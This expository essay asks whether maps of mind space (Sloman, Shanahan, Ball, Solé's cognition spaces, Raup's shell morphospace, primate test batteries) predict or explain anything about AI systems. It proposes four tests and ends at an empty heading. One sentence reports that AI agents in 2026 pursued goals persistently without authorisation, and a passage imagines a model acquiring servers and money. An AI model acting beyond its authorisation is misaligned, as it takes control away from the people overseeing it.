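# Whether maps of mind space predict or explain anything about AI systems

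## What a map of mind space is, and what it would have to do to count as a theory

A mind-space map places minds, actual or possible, along two or more dimensions. Philosophers, biologists and AI researchers have drawn such maps with dimensions like agency, reasoning ability or resemblance to humans, and have put animals, people, robots and language models on them. The idea goes back to the computer scientist Aaron Sloman, who argued in a 1984 paper that minds do not lie along a single scale (quoted in Ball, *The Book of Minds*, 2022). In *The Space of Possible Minds*, Shanahan (2018) includes minds that evolved on Earth, extraterrestrial minds, minds that could have evolved but never did, and every form of artificial intelligence that people might build.

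Anyone can draw two axes and place names between them. Whether readers can learn anything about AI systems from the map that its author did not put there depends on how the positions were determined and what can be inferred from them.

### Two plots side by side

*Mapping Intelligence* (Bhatnagar, Alexandrova and colleagues, 2018) places side by side two plots that differ sharply in this respect. One comes from "Conscious exotica", a 2016 essay by Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London. Its axes are human-likeness and capacity for consciousness, and it has room for the exotica of the title, entities that are conscious but extremely unlike anything in terrestrial biology. Shanahan positioned a wide range of beings on the plot using his own judgment, not a test or survey.

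The other plot shows children, chimpanzees and orangutans by their scores on two groups of tasks. *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) is the source of the data. It gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. Each participant spent three to five hours on the tasks, over several days. Ten tasks dealt with the physical world: following a reward as cups change places, judging which of two quantities is larger, reaching food with a stick. The other six dealt with other agents, such as following an experimenter's gaze or copying a demonstrated solution.

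On the physical tasks the children and the chimpanzees both answered correctly in about 68% of trials, and the orangutans in about 59%. On the social tasks the children reached about 74%, while the two ape species managed only 33 to 36%. (The absolute figures mean little, as Herrmann and colleagues point out, because a guesser would get half or a third of the trials right in some tasks and none in others. The comparison between groups on the same tasks is what counts.)

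Bhatnagar and colleagues see a "trade-off between completeness and empirical grounding" in the two maps. Shanahan's plane can include anything a reader can name but has no data, while the ape plot is based on 243 individuals but covers only three kinds of them. The trade-off arises because measuring positions requires a test that everything on the plot can take. A test that involves reaching for a cup excludes chatbots, and a written one excludes chimpanzees. Few test batteries work across several species, let alone across animals and software, and Bhatnagar and colleagues give this shortage as one reason for proposing a shared atlas of intelligence.

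### Axes, placements and two kinds of map

An axis is a quality that minds have to different degrees and by which a map orders them. A placement assigns a system to a position on the map. The author of a figurative map, such as Shanahan's plot, sets the positions by judgement. Bhatnagar and colleagues describe such maps as resting on general knowledge and intuition, without measured data. A measured map, such as the ape plot, takes its positions from a procedure that other people can repeat.

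Even a measured axis depends on a decision about which skills to group together. Herrmann and colleagues took their division into physical and social skills from an earlier theoretical analysis of primate cognition by two of the team, Michael Tomasello and Josep Call, and built the test battery around it, rather than deriving it from their results. A single score for physical skills hides differences between tasks. Children and chimpanzees both scored about 68%, but the children did better at keeping track of a hidden object, and the chimpanzees did better when the containers swapped places, when they had to combine two quantities and when they had to use a tool.

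Adding axes to a map does not make it less figurative. *Preliminaries to artificial consciousness* (2024) replaces the single scale of consciousness with a profile of many dimensions, including sensory richness, vigilance and comprehension of meaning. It allows that a machine or an animal might have dimensions that humans lack, as a bat has echolocation. The paper calls its comparison of human and non-human profiles a "speculative illustration".

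A map can be based on measurements and still not be about minds. Bhatnagar and colleagues reproduce a plot from a 2007 survey by Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner, which recorded how much mind people ascribe to various beings, from robots to the dead. Principal component analysis, a method that finds the directions along which data vary most, reduced the answers to two axes: agency, and experience (the capacity to feel). The map counts as measured because other researchers can repeat the survey, but a robot's position on it reflects the respondents' opinions of robots. Researchers also disagree about the number of axes. According to *Perceived AGI* (2026), later work has proposed three dimensions (body, heart and mind), more than three, or a single continuum.

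Bhatnagar and colleagues also sorted the maps they had collected by apparent purpose, and the result did not match the division between figurative and measured maps. They judged that the ape plot was meant to explain, and that two maps from their figurative collection were meant to forecast: Hans Moravec's chart of the computing speed and storage of living and inanimate things, and Max Tegmark's picture of human competences as a landscape in which height stands for time, or progress in AI. A map with no measurements behind it may therefore be meant to forecast, but that intention is no evidence that the forecast is good.

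### Prediction and explanation

When a barometer's needle falls, bad weather is likely, because the needle and the weather both depend on the state of the atmosphere. A sailor does well to act on the reading, even though the needle doesn't cause the storm and pushing it down by hand would not bring rain.

A forecast needs only a dependable correlation, but an explanation has to identify something that helps produce the outcome, so that changing it would change the outcome. Suppose a language model's position on an axis labelled "reasoning" forecasts how well it will do in a law examination that is new to it. The model may have some capacity for reasoning that it uses in both the reasoning tests and the examination. Or bigger models with more training text may do better at nearly everything, including the tests and the examination. In that case the position, like the barometer, predicts the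 result without helping to produce it, and the label on the axis explains nothing. The forecast could succeed either way, so its success doesn't show which account is right.

The ape study shows how a map can contribute to an explanation without being one. It tested two competing hypotheses about human evolution. If humans simply have more general intelligence than other apes, children should lead by a similar margin on every kind of task. If humans evolved special skills for learning within a cultural group, there should be an age, before schooling, at which children match apes on physical tasks but already surpass them on social ones. Herrmann and colleagues found the second pattern. The difference between species had an effect size (eta squared, roughly the share of variation in scores associated with species) of 0.72 in the social domain and 0.14 in the physical. The positions on the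 plot are evidence for choosing between the hypotheses, but explaining those positions would require an account of selection in cultural groups, which the plot does not contain.

### Four tests

Four questions separate a picture from a theory here, and they apply to any mind-space map, whoever drew it.

The repeatability test is whether others can repeat the placement. In the ape study, a second observer scored video of all the children's and chimpanzees' trials and a fifth of the orangutans', and agreed with the first observer in 98 to 99% of cases. Other laboratories then used the battery on other species. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) tested 13 macaques and 5 baboons in Göttingen, *The lemur baseline* extended the battery to lemurs, and *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* (Pika,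 Sima and colleagues, 2020) adapted it for eight hand-raised ravens, which point with their beaks. The monkey and raven studies used the original ape scores for comparison and did not test apes again. They therefore show that other people can carry out the procedure, but not that they would get the same scores for the same animals.

Repeatable results also don't show that the test is fair to every species. Schmitt and colleagues warn that the tasks were designed with human skills in mind and may underestimate other primates. Pika and colleagues add that some of the labels overstate what the tasks measure. They argue that gaze following, which the battery classes as "theory of mind", is at most a precursor of understanding what another creature thinks.

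These difficulties don't yet arise for Shanahan's plane, because there is no agreed way to decide where an animal belongs on it. Another author might place the same animal elsewhere. Two years after the essay, Shanahan said that consciousness needs to be broken down into aspects that occur together in humans but could occur separately in a machine. He also favours a view, taken from Wittgenstein, that casts doubt on whether there has to be a fact about what is conscious. If he is right on either point, nobody could yet measure consciousness on a single axis.

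*Does the map forecast data that were not used to draw it?* This is the forecast test. A map doesn't pass by fitting the scores it was built from, since a summary always resembles what it summarises. The test is to place a system using some tasks and then forecast its results on others, or to predict where a new kind of system will fall before anyone has tested it. Pika and colleagues did something like the latter with ravens. They predicted that ravens would differ from great apes only in the physical domain, basing this on what biologists knew about ravens' social life and not on the geometry of the map. The ravens scored very similarly to adult apes on all three social scales, as predicted, but also on two of the three physical scales, quantities and causality. The prediction was a partial success, but the group of birds was very small and one stopped taking part.

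*Does the map beat a simple baseline?* For AI systems, this may be the hardest of the four tests to pass honestly. If a model's size, or its average score over many tests, predicts its behaviour as well as its position on an elaborate map does, the map's extra axes add no predictive power. In the primate work, the obvious simple predictor of cognitive skill is brain size, which implies that apes should outscore monkeys. But Schmitt and colleagues found largely comparable results. Chimpanzees did better than macaques in experiments on spatial understanding and tool use, and did no better in any of the social tasks.

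An average score does badly on the ape data as well. With equal weight for the two domains, the children average about 71%, the chimpanzees about 51% and the orangutans about 47%. A reader with only these averages would conclude that two-year-olds are ahead of chimpanzees in general, when the whole gap is in the social domain. A second axis therefore describes the data better than a single number. But to pass the baseline test, a map has to do better than the average on data its author has not yet seen, and a plot of three group means cannot show this.

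The intervention test is whether moving a system along an axis changes its behaviour in the way the map implies. It separates axes that stand for causes of behaviour from those that only correlate with it, as a barometer reading correlates with the weather. If an axis stands for a cause, changing a system's position on it should change the corresponding behaviour and leave alone the behaviour that the map assigns to other axes. Training that raised a model's "reasoning" but also its performance at everything else would not support an axis for reasoning in particular.

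None of the animal studies attempted this. They compared existing species, and nobody can move a chimpanzee along the social axis without changing the rest of the animal. AI systems are much better subjects in this respect, because a developer can train a model further, or alter its internal activations while it runs, and compare its behavior before and after.

The tests build on one another to some extent. If others can reproduce a map's placements, the map is a record of measurements. If it also forecasts new data better than model size or an average score does, it is a useful instrument, like a barometer. If it passes the intervention test as well, it has a claim to be a theory, because its axes then correspond to something that affects what minds do.

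Not everyone who draws these maps wants them to pass all four tests, and there are four broad views of what the maps are for. Some writers treat a map as an aid to thought and value it for the questions it raises. The synopsis of a talk by Philip Ball from AISB (2026), a British society for AI research, for example, mentions the moral rights of animals and the prospect of sentient AI. Biologists who study morphospaces, which are spaces of possible forms with some regions occupied and others empty, hold that the pattern of gaps can help explain why certain minds exist and others do not. A third view, from psychometrics, the science of mental testing, treats a map as a set of measurements and judges it by its forecasts. Sceptics hold that coordinates only summarise what a system does, and that any explanation has to come from the mechanisms inside it.

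## Maps as aids to thought

On the most modest of the four views, a mind-space map is worth having for the same reason as a pilot's checklist, which predicts nothing about the flight but makes the crew look at things they might otherwise forget. Someone who holds this view can accept that a plot like Shanahan's fails all four tests and still find it useful.

The case for maps as aids to thought is strongest for minds that nobody can test, such as extraterrestrials or AI systems that engineers have yet to build. Shanahan's essay, whose opening appears in RealClearBooks' *Conscious exotica* (2020), includes minds from other planets "even if we are alone in the Cosmos". Only a figurative map of such minds is possible. People who refuse to draw one may fall back on an older picture, a ladder with humans at the top. A crude map that replaces a worse one does some good, even if half the minds on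 it are in the wrong place.

### Sloman against one boundary and one scale

Sloman began his 1984 paper with the variety of minds. In the passages that Ball (2022) quotes, he writes that adults differ from infants, people of one culture from people of another, humans from chimpanzees, dogs and mice, and all of these from machines. He adds that machines also differ from one another, since identical computers can behave very differently when they run different programs.

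Computer scientists had already explored many types of mechanism, and Sloman took their variety as evidence that the space of possible systems has many divisions. He concluded that no single major boundary separates things with minds from things without.

Sloman also rejected the idea that minds lie along one line, from dim to bright, with no sharp break anywhere. He expected "not two but many extremes", and he included in the space thermostats and engine speed controllers, which hardly anyone would call minds.

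The ape study shows why it is hard to rank minds on a single scale. Children led on some physical skills and chimpanzees on others, and nobody can say which did better overall without first deciding how much each skill counts. The difficulty grows with the number of skills. If two minds are compared on ten abilities and the lead on each is decided by a coin toss, one mind will lead on all ten in only 1 comparison out of 512. But if real abilities mostly rise and fall together, a single scale loses little information, and only measurement can show whether they do.

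Sloman wanted researchers to "examine the many detailed similarities and differences between systems" instead of relying on the boundary or the scale. They would describe what each mind can and cannot do, including internal abilities such as recognising a face or appreciating a poem, and then explain what enables different minds to acquire their abilities. This is more ambitious than the modest view because it aims at explanation. It also fits badly with some of the plots that Sloman inspired, because a plane with two smooth axes has room for an intermediate mind between any two others, whereas Sloman thought the space was full of discontinuities. A long table of abilities would be closer to what he described.

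### What Shanahan and Ball claim

Shanahan wants to understand the structure of the space "in some kind of principled way", and so far he offers a set of questions: how consciousness is distributed through the space, whether a sufficiently intelligent mind is bound to be conscious, and whether human-level intelligence requires consciousness. He is inclined to answer no to the last. He imagines an AI system that is clearly aware of its surroundings but feels no emotion and cannot suffer.

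A map turns these questions into questions about which regions can be occupied. For example, whether intelligence requires consciousness becomes whether anything could occupy the region where intelligence is high and consciousness is absent. Drawing the map doesn't settle the question, but it makes the empty region easy to notice.

In *The Book of Minds*, Ball suggests that one dimension of mind space might be intelligence, meaning how much information a mind processes in turning a stimulus into a response, and another might be experience, or how much inner life it has. Memory and purpose are other candidates, but he says "we don't yet know what the coordinates are". On his account, computers have plenty of intelligence and no experience, while babies may have less intelligence than adults but no less experience. Humans form a cloud in this space, perhaps with chimpanzees nearby and birds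 and octopuses further off, and he asks what sorts of mind might lie elsewhere.

Ball's boldest use of the map is against artificial general intelligence, which he describes as machines that can do everything humans can. He argues that if humans occupy one location among many, there is no particular reason to steer AI towards it. This doesn't follow from the map alone. Even if the human location is nothing special, a company may want a machine that does human jobs because people will pay to have them done. But to answer Ball, the company has to give that reason instead of assuming that AI naturally leads to human-level ability.

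### Three jobs for a figurative map

Maps of mind space need the least accuracy when they are used to break the habit of ranking minds on a single scale. Once readers see that a computer can be above a baby on one axis and below it on another, they can see that "which is more advanced?" is an incomplete question. This works even if Ball has misjudged both positions, as long as minds can differ in this way. The synopsis of his talk for AISB adds a reason to break the habit, as it warns against both anthropomorphizing AI and the opposite error of devaluing human cognition as a machine-like process.

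A map can also suggest kinds of mind that nobody had considered. If a mind can have or lack each of four qualities, there are sixteen combinations, and familiar creatures are examples of only some. For each of the others, one can ask whether such a mind is impossible, or possible but never built. Shanahan's AI system that is aware but cannot suffer is one such combination. The technology writer Kevin Kelly tried something similar on his blog, The Technium, by listing possible minds, though he acknowledged that the list might contradict itself. He assumed that a mind better in some dimensions is worse in others. That assumption would rule out some combinations permanently, and a list or drawing cannot confirm it.

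A map can also show where two people disagree. Ball reports a view called biopsychism, which holds that all organisms have minds of sorts because they are alive. A biopsychist and a sceptic might agree that a bacterium processes little information but disagree completely about whether it feels anything. On a single scale of "mind" they would seem to disagree about everything, but a map with one axis for information processing and another for feeling would show that they disagree only about feeling.

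Other disputes are about the axes themselves. Ball is willing to draw an axis for experience, while Shanahan doubts that there must always be a fact about what is conscious. Moving the dots on a map won't settle this dispute, but it helps to know that it is about the axis rather than the positions of the dots.

### How to judge an aid to thought

The fair way to judge a map as an aid to thought is by the questions and tests it leads to. It fails if its users only ask what they asked before. A new question is more useful if its answer isn't known in advance and someone could find it out.

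Sloman told Ball that his thinking had "largely been ignored", but Ball replies that several leading AI researchers credit Sloman's paper with a catalytic effect. That effect is hard to check without an experiment that followed from the paper. There is smaller evidence of influence in *Possible Minds*, slides for a course at MIT, where Bach (2015) cites Sloman and asks which functions are specific to the human mind and which could be different. Bhatnagar and colleagues also drew on a collection of such figurative maps when they proposed a shared atlas, so those maps did at least lead towards measurement.

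Ball's own book offers a test of whether a map changes its user's habits. In the review *All manner of mind*, Francescotti (2023) finds that Ball sides with Sloman against one major division between things with minds and things without. Yet Ball's working definition is that an entity has a mind if there is something it is like to be that entity, and he declares that "every robot and computer ever built (on this planet) is mindless". This looks much like the single boundary that Sloman wanted to abandon. Ball does allow for degrees of "mindedness", and he worries that he may be repeating the bias against animal minds that he deplored earlier. Francescotti also points out that intelligence, memory and forward thinking could arguably exist without any subjective feel, in which case the definition excludes much of what the map is supposed to cover.

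The maps have helped people raise useful questions but have led to few tests, and it is unclear how much the drawings themselves contributed. Sloman made his case in prose, and a table of abilities would show just as well that minds don't fit on a single ladder. A plot makes gaps easier to see, but it usually shows only two dimensions at a time. A review of *The Book of Minds* (2022) on a popular science blog criticizes this limit and says that placing things in the space seems to take "a lot of guesswork". This is acceptable in an aid to thought as long as its users remember that the placements are guesses.

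### Mistaking the drawing for the thing drawn

In his book *When Maps Become the World* (2020), the philosopher Rasmus Grønfeldt Winther compares scientific theories to maps. He uses the term "pernicious reification" for the error of conflating a map with its territory and then permitting no other map. Winther (2019), in *Cutting the Cord*, an article that builds on the book, divides this error into three habits. Map users universalize when they apply one grid to everything, narrow when they insist on one oversimplified map, and ontologize when they forget that the map is not the territory.

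The book seems to treat ontologizing, the last of these, more gently. According to Bobadilla's *Rasmus Grønfeldt Winther, When Maps become the World*, to ontologize is to use a representation in the world, whether by testing it, teaching with it or changing something. Scientists can hardly avoid this. The harm comes from overrating what one representation can do or from excluding alternatives.

Winther's main examples are maps with an empire at the centre. The Romans measured distance in radial lines from Rome, and a Ming dynasty map surrounds China with distorted versions of Arabia, Africa and Japan. An axis of human-likeness, such as the one on Shanahan's plot, is built the same way, since it measures each being's distance from us. An octopus and a chess program might both belong at its far end, although they have almost nothing in common except being unlike humans. Winther objects to treating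 such a map as the only correct view, but not to starting from one's own position, because everyone has to start somewhere.

Winther proposes two remedies. The first, assumption archaeology, uncovers the assumptions behind a map. For a map of mind space, this would include asking who chose the axes and which beings they had in mind. The second, an integration platform, sets several maps side by side so that users can compare their strengths. A simple example is a table that lists the properties of the Mercator projection and seventeen others. Replacing one favourite map with another is not a remedy, and Winther criticises Arno Peters, who attacked the Mercator world map, for teaching that his own projection was the only way to see the world. A writer who rejects the ladder of minds but then treats a single two-axis plot as the truth makes the same mistake.

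The Map Room's *Edney Reviews ‘When Maps Become the World’* (2021) quotes the historian of cartography Matthew Edney, who thinks Winther relies on "outmoded and deeply flawed concepts" of what a map is. Bobadilla likes the book but wishes Winther had said more about how maps and scientific representations differ, and he suspects that Winther risks reifying his own analogy.

Maps of minds differ from road maps in an important way, because nobody can check their distances independently of the map. A traveller with a bad road map finds out when the town isn't there, and surveyors can measure the distance between two towns without looking at any map. The distance between an octopus and a chatbot exists only because someone drew it on a figurative map.

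### Arguing from nearness

Suppose an author places a chatbot close to humans on a map because it talks like them. A reader sees the two neighbouring dots and concludes that the chatbot probably shares other human traits, such as being hurt by insults or remembering tomorrow what it promised today. But the author based the chatbot's position only on how it talks, so that position contains no information about hurt or memory.

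Invented scores show how little the nearness means, since changing the axes can change which neighbour is nearest without any change in what is being mapped. If humans and the chatbot score 9 out of 10 for conversation and chimpanzees score 1, then on that axis alone the chatbot is in the same place as humans, and chimpanzees are 8 points away. Suppose a second axis, for bodily needs such as food and sleep, gives humans and chimpanzees 9 and the chatbot 0. Chimpanzees are still 8 points from humans, but the chatbot is now 9 away, so chimpanzees are nearer. If the conversation axis is then stretched by half, on the ground that language matters more, chimpanzees move to 12 points away and the chatbot is nearer again.

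Nearness does support conclusions on land. Two villages a mile apart usually have the same weather because the same air passes over both. The chatbot argument would need a similar link between fluent talk and the other traits. Until recently, everything that could hold a long conversation was human, so the traits always came together. But humans are a single species, with one kind of body and a shared evolutionary history. A chatbot became fluent in a different way, by training on text that people wrote. Ball makes the general point that even if a machine could mimic our minds, it need not have the same kind of mind. *Only what is alive can be conscious* quotes the neuroscientist Anil Seth describing anthropomorphism as projecting humanlike qualities onto things because of similarities that may be only superficial.

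Placing the chatbot far from humans because it has no body also does not show that it lacks any particular mental trait. Using a system's position to infer whether it has an unobserved trait requires evidence that the position and the trait go together in systems of that kind.

### If we reason only through maps

*The space of systems and the space of maps*, a post on the Alignment Forum, an AI safety research discussion site, argues that maps are unavoidable. The space of all possible intelligent systems is much larger than the set of systems that exist, and we have no direct access to it. This is obvious for systems nobody has built. The post holds that we also lack direct access, in a weaker sense, to systems we can interact with, because we interpret what they do through earlier experience, theories and cultural biases, and often don't understand their complexity.

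We do have "maps", a word the post uses very broadly to include a replicable description of how engineers trained a model, an ethnographic study, the theory of evolution and a historical analysis of technological trends. On this account, anyone who reasons about intelligent systems is applying a few of the possible maps to a few of the possible systems. People who disagree about AI are often using different maps or talking about different systems.

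If every way of thinking counts as a map, then calling Shanahan's plot "only a map" is no objection to it, since a table of test scores is a map too. For the same reason, our need for maps can't justify choosing the plot over its rivals, or any one map over another. *The space of systems and the space of maps* argues that maps for AI safety should do more than stimulate thought. They should also be general, precise, accurate and useful, though the paper acknowledges that these aims conflict. Information theory, for instance, covers a very wide range of systems but by itself gives little guidance on how to reach a good outcome.

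Existing systems are out of reach only in the weaker sense, so people can correct their mistakes about them. Someone who expects a chatbot to remember yesterday's conversation can ask it and find out. Nobody can check a future system this way, so predictions about it depend on whether a map made for one part of the space still holds in another. The post recommends working out which features of a map are specific to the part it was made for, or starting from maps that are already general, "confirmed by experiment, and falsifiable". Figurative maps of minds don't meet that standard. The modest view may be enough for a reader who wants better questions, but engineers who have to make an unbuilt system safe need something stronger.

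The post adds that maps can affect which systems people build, and that some maps serve as blueprints. If developers picture progress as a ladder with humans near the top, they have a reason to aim for the human level, and the systems they build may then make the ladder look like something they discovered.

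## Maps as explanations of which minds exist

Biologists have drawn morphospaces, or spaces of possible forms, since the 1960s, and a few researchers now use the same method for minds. They expect the pattern of occupied and empty regions to explain something, which a map used only as an aid to thought doesn't have to do. Past work on shells shows how much such a map can do under good conditions.

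### Raup's shells

The paleontologist David Raup introduced the idea in 1966, in *Geometric analysis of shell coiling; general problems*. A snail's shell is roughly a tube that coils around an axis and widens as it grows. Each half of a clam's shell is too, though less obviously. Ubukata, a geologist at Shizuoka University, lists three quantities that determine the coiling in Raup's model: how fast the tube widens with each turn, the relative width of the hollow at the centre of the coil, and how fast the tube moves along the axis.

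Any three values generate a shell. If the tube doubles in width with every turn, it is eight times as wide after three turns. The shell is a flat coil like a nautilus's if the tube doesn't move along the axis, and a tall spire if it moves a lot. A very high rate of widening gives a clam, whose shell opens out before completing a single turn. Raup used analog and digital computers to draw the results, including shells that are possible in theory but don't occur in nature.

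Saunders, Work and Nikolaeva (2002), in *Shell Geometry in Paleozoic Ammonoids*, recall that Raup found real species of coiled molluscs in only a small part of this space. Raup also studied ammonoids, extinct relatives of squid, and concluded that no single function explained their position in the space. They seemed to occupy a region that kept several problems small at once.

In *Morphospaces, the Possible, and the Actual*, an introduction to Raup's paper, Solé explains that if evolution could freely explore every form over millions of years and in very different environments, shells should fill the space more or less evenly. They don't, so something probably restricts them, but the gaps alone don't show what. A missing shell might be impossible to grow or too weak to survive, or no animal may have had an ancestor with a similar enough shell. The full title of the paper by Saunders and colleagues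 lists function, ancestry, external factors and luck as causes.

Raup's map has advantages over figurative maps of minds because its positions are measured and its model generates a shell for every point. With the model, a biologist can pick an empty point, make the missing shell, and test whether it floats badly or cracks easily.

Even so, the map depends on its model. Tursch (1997) objected that Raup's model works only for strictly cone-shaped spirals, whereas many shells change their proportions as they grow, and he questioned whether the spread of shells in the space supports any evolutionary conclusions. The axes also vary. An ammonoid plot at Palaeontology Online uses the shape of the tube's cross-section in place of movement along the axis, so a gap in one version of the space may not be a gap in the other.

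### Three spaces for cognition

Biologists have never agreed on a definition of life, and some have turned to comparing many cases in a common space. *Cognition spaces* (Solé, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) proposes the same strategy for cognition, with three spaces of three axes each. It treats cognition as a graded capacity to sense, process and act on information, so a cell, a brain and a chatbot can all have some of it.

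| Space | Axes | Some occupants |
|---|---|---|
| Basal (without neurons) | spatial, computational and developmental complexity | bacteria, slime moulds, lab-grown miniature organs |
| Neural | agency, computational complexity, interaction between agents | ant colonies, fish schools, humans, robots |
| Human–AI | the AI's cognitive complexity, human feedback control, depth of exchange | a person with an early chatbot, a person with a language model |

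In the neural space, ant colonies are high on interaction although each ant is simple. Honeybee colonies lie further along the agency axis because individual bees learn and remember. Artificial systems cluster where computation is high and agency is low, and a wide gap on the agency axis separates them from most organisms. Solé and colleagues explain the gap by how people build machines. An organism survives only through its own activity, whereas people can copy, pause or restart a program without loss to it. People also choose the program's goals, and its failures rarely harm it irreversibly.

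Engineers have sometimes tried to build systems on the other side of the gap. In the early days of cybernetics, the study of control and feedback, Grey Walter built small robot "turtles" whose minimal circuits produced rich behaviour. Whenever W. Ross Ashby's homeostat left its viable range, it rewired itself at random until it was stable again.

The paper is less clear about what the gaps mean in general. It says that the empty regions of the basal space "do not indicate impossible forms of cognition", because evolution has used only a narrow set of designs and laboratories favour familiar materials. But its closing discussion calls the gaps in all three spaces "reflections of deep constraints and trade-offs". Each statement could be true of different gaps, but the maps don't show which gaps each one applies to. The abstract lists evolutionary contingencies, physical constraints and design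 limitations as causes. These cover nearly every reason why something might not exist, so the explanation would fit almost any gap and could hardly be wrong about a particular one.

The best evidence for the view comes from hybrids, which combine living and engineered parts. The slime mould *Physarum* normally spreads irregularly towards food. When researchers put it in a maze or on a network of channels, its flows settle into short routes between the food sources. Solé and colleagues model this as minimising a quantity that rises with each tube's length and with the square of the flow through it, and falls as the tube conducts better. The short route results from both the mould's thickening of useful tubes and the walls supplied by the experimenter.

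Lab-grown miniature organs show something similar. They usually stay shapeless in uniform surroundings, but miniature brains supplied with a flow of fluid develop layers like those of the cortex. In these cases, researchers changed one condition and a system became more complex. This is a small version of the intervention test, and it suggests that part of the cube's empty space was empty because the right surroundings were missing. However, the experiments would support that claim even without the cube.

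### Agency as staying in existence

Much depends on what the agency axis measures. Solé and colleagues define agency as a system's capacity to regulate its dealings with the environment so as to maintain itself as an organised entity. They also propose a formula, in two steps:

J(π) = 𝔼( ∫₀ᵀ V(x(t), E(t)) dt | π )

𝒜 = |∂J/∂π|

Here x(t) is the state of the system at time t, such as how much energy a bacterium has left, and E(t) is the state of its environment, such as where the sugar is. V is viability, or how far the system is from falling apart for good, so a starving bacterium has a low V. The policy π gives the probability of each action the system could take in each situation. The integral adds up viability from now until a time horizon T, and 𝔼 averages over the possible outcomes of following π.

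J is therefore the total viability a system can expect from behaving as it does. Agency, 𝒜, is how sensitive J is to changes in that behaviour.

Suppose a bacterium that swims towards sugar has an expected total viability of 80, and one that swims at random has only 30. A language model's files stay safe on a company's servers whether the model answers the next thousand questions well or badly, so suppose its expected viability is 100 in both cases. By this standard the bacterium has more agency, because its behaviour makes more difference to its survival.

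The formula has a flaw if taken literally. A bacterium that could adjust only its swimming speed, and had evolved the best speed for its survival, would get an agency of zero. The slope at the top of a curve is zero, so a slight change of speed would make almost no difference to J. The idea behind the formula requires comparing a policy with clearly worse ones, as in the example with 80 and 30, rather than with ones that differ only slightly.

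Comparing two kinds of system would also be hard, because someone would have to decide how much battery charge in a robot equals how much sugar in a cell. Solé and colleagues don't report a value of 𝒜 for any system on their plot. They placed the systems on the agency axis by judgement, so the map is figurative despite the formula.

The choice of horizon T and the choice of situation can also move a system a long way along the axis. A company may retire a model that answers badly, so answers that make no difference to the model's survival within an hour may decide whether it survives two years. A language model in a chat window can do little to affect whether it keeps running, but the same model could do a lot if it had access to servers and money to rent more of them. That access would raise its agency without changing anything inside the model.

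The definition also determines what can be predicted from a low position. A hospital patient might depend completely on machines and staff to stay alive, but spend the day running a business by phone. The formula gives her little agency because her choices hardly affect her survival, even though she is far from passive. Low agency in this sense means only that a system's behaviour has little effect on whether it survives, so it can't be used to predict how stubbornly the system will pursue some other goal.

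In 2026, AI agents pursued goals persistently and without authorisation, although such systems rate low on an axis that defines agency as self-maintenance. Their behaviour doesn't refute the formula behind the axis, because the formula doesn't measure persistence in pursuing goals. But anyone who took "low agency" on the map to mean "unlikely to act on its own" would have predicted that behaviour badly.

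### What a space without distances can show

Solé and colleagues say that they placed systems relative to one another and that their spaces are not metric, meaning that no rule gives the distance between any two points. Many conclusions that readers would naturally draw from a picture of such a space therefore have no basis.

Raup's space has this problem in a mild form. Widening per turn and movement along the axis are different kinds of quantity, and nothing fixes how much of one is worth how much of the other. Whether a given snail is "closer" to a nautilus or to a clam therefore has no answer, for the same reason that stretching an axis could change the chatbot's nearest neighbour. But differences along one axis can still be compared, and a shell can lie between two others on a straight line. The share of the cube that real shells fill also means something, because stretching an axis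 multiplies the volume of every region by the same factor. (It does depend on where the author chooses to end the axes.)

The cognition spaces offer less, because relative placement gives at most an order. Suppose an author ranks three machines and three organisms by agency and draws the machines at 1, 2 and 3 and the organisms at 8, 9 and 10, which leaves a large gap between the groups. Another author could draw the same six systems at 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 without changing any comparison, and the gap would disappear. If only the order carries information, then the width of a gap, the tightness of a cluster and the midpoint between two systems are products of the drawing.

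This is a problem for the paper's main finding, that clusters lie apart with large empty regions between them, because that is a claim about distances and sizes. The paper also makes a more modest claim that doesn't depend on distances or sizes. It ranks artificial systems below most organisms for agency, on the grounds that a program's existence doesn't depend on what it does. Someone could check that reason case by case, but a table would present it as well as a map does.

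The number of examples matters too. If each of the three axes has five levels, the cube has 125 cells. A plot of thirty systems must leave at least 95 of them empty, even if nothing restricts which systems can exist. Saunders and colleagues report that Raup's ammonoid sample had 405 genera. Scattering 405 points at random over the same cells would leave only about five empty, so large gaps in a sample of that size need an explanation. A cognition space would need a comparable sample, chosen by a rule that didn't depend on which systems made an interesting picture. Solé and colleagues instead discuss selected examples, and they acknowledge that current experimental methods bias what people can build and study.

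### The region that language models filled

The human–AI space maps pairs of a person and an artificial system, but its axes are unclear. In the text of the version that Solé and colleagues posted on January 19, 2026, the axes are the AI's cognitive complexity, the depth of exchange, and human feedback control, meaning the person's ability to monitor and correct the interaction. In the figure caption, human cognitive complexity replaces feedback control.

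The difference affects the paper's main warning about this space. The paper describes a "humanbot", a person so closely tied to an AI, and so poorly able to regulate the relationship, that the exchange amplifies errors or delusions. In the healthy counterpart, the pair is just as close but the person stays in control. The text adds that the bad outcome doesn't require low cognitive capacity. Two equally brilliant people, one in control and one losing touch with reality, could therefore occupy the same point on the caption's axes and be separated only by the axis of feedback control.

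The paper predicts that humanbots will become more prominent over the coming decades. Researchers could test this if they had a way to measure feedback control and followed many users over time. So far the prediction has no number or date, and it is based on what the authors know about people and chatbots, not on the shape of the space.

The arrival of large language models is a more telling case. Solé and colleagues write that the region of the human–AI space with high cognitive complexity and rich exchange in language was largely empty for a long time. Large language models then filled it.

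A map of mind space records where systems are, so it cannot show whether a region is empty because such systems are impossible or because nobody has built one. In 2010, one person might have said that the region on this map was empty because machines cannot hold a rich conversation, and another that nobody had built the right machine yet. Both would have expected an empty region, so the map could not have favoured either explanation.

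A long search makes an absence more informative. Shelled animals have had hundreds of millions of years, across many lineages and environments, to produce the missing forms. Engineers had spent only decades on conversation, with a small range of methods, so that gap was weaker evidence. The agency gap is weaker evidence still, because most developers want software that people can pause and copy. Few have tried to build other kinds of system, so the gap would exist whether or not such systems are difficult to build.

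To separate the two cases, a theorist has to add a specific constraint and an argument for which regions it rules out, neither of which is on the map. For shells, this might be a calculation that a certain form would break under water pressure. For conversation, someone in 2010 might have argued that fluent speech needs a body, and so predicted that no system without one would ever occupy the region. That claim would have been wrong, but useful because evidence could count against it. If an author instead attributes an empty region to "design limitations" and then, once a new design fills it, says that the limitation has gone, no outcome could have counted against the explanation.

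### Placing a system by experiment

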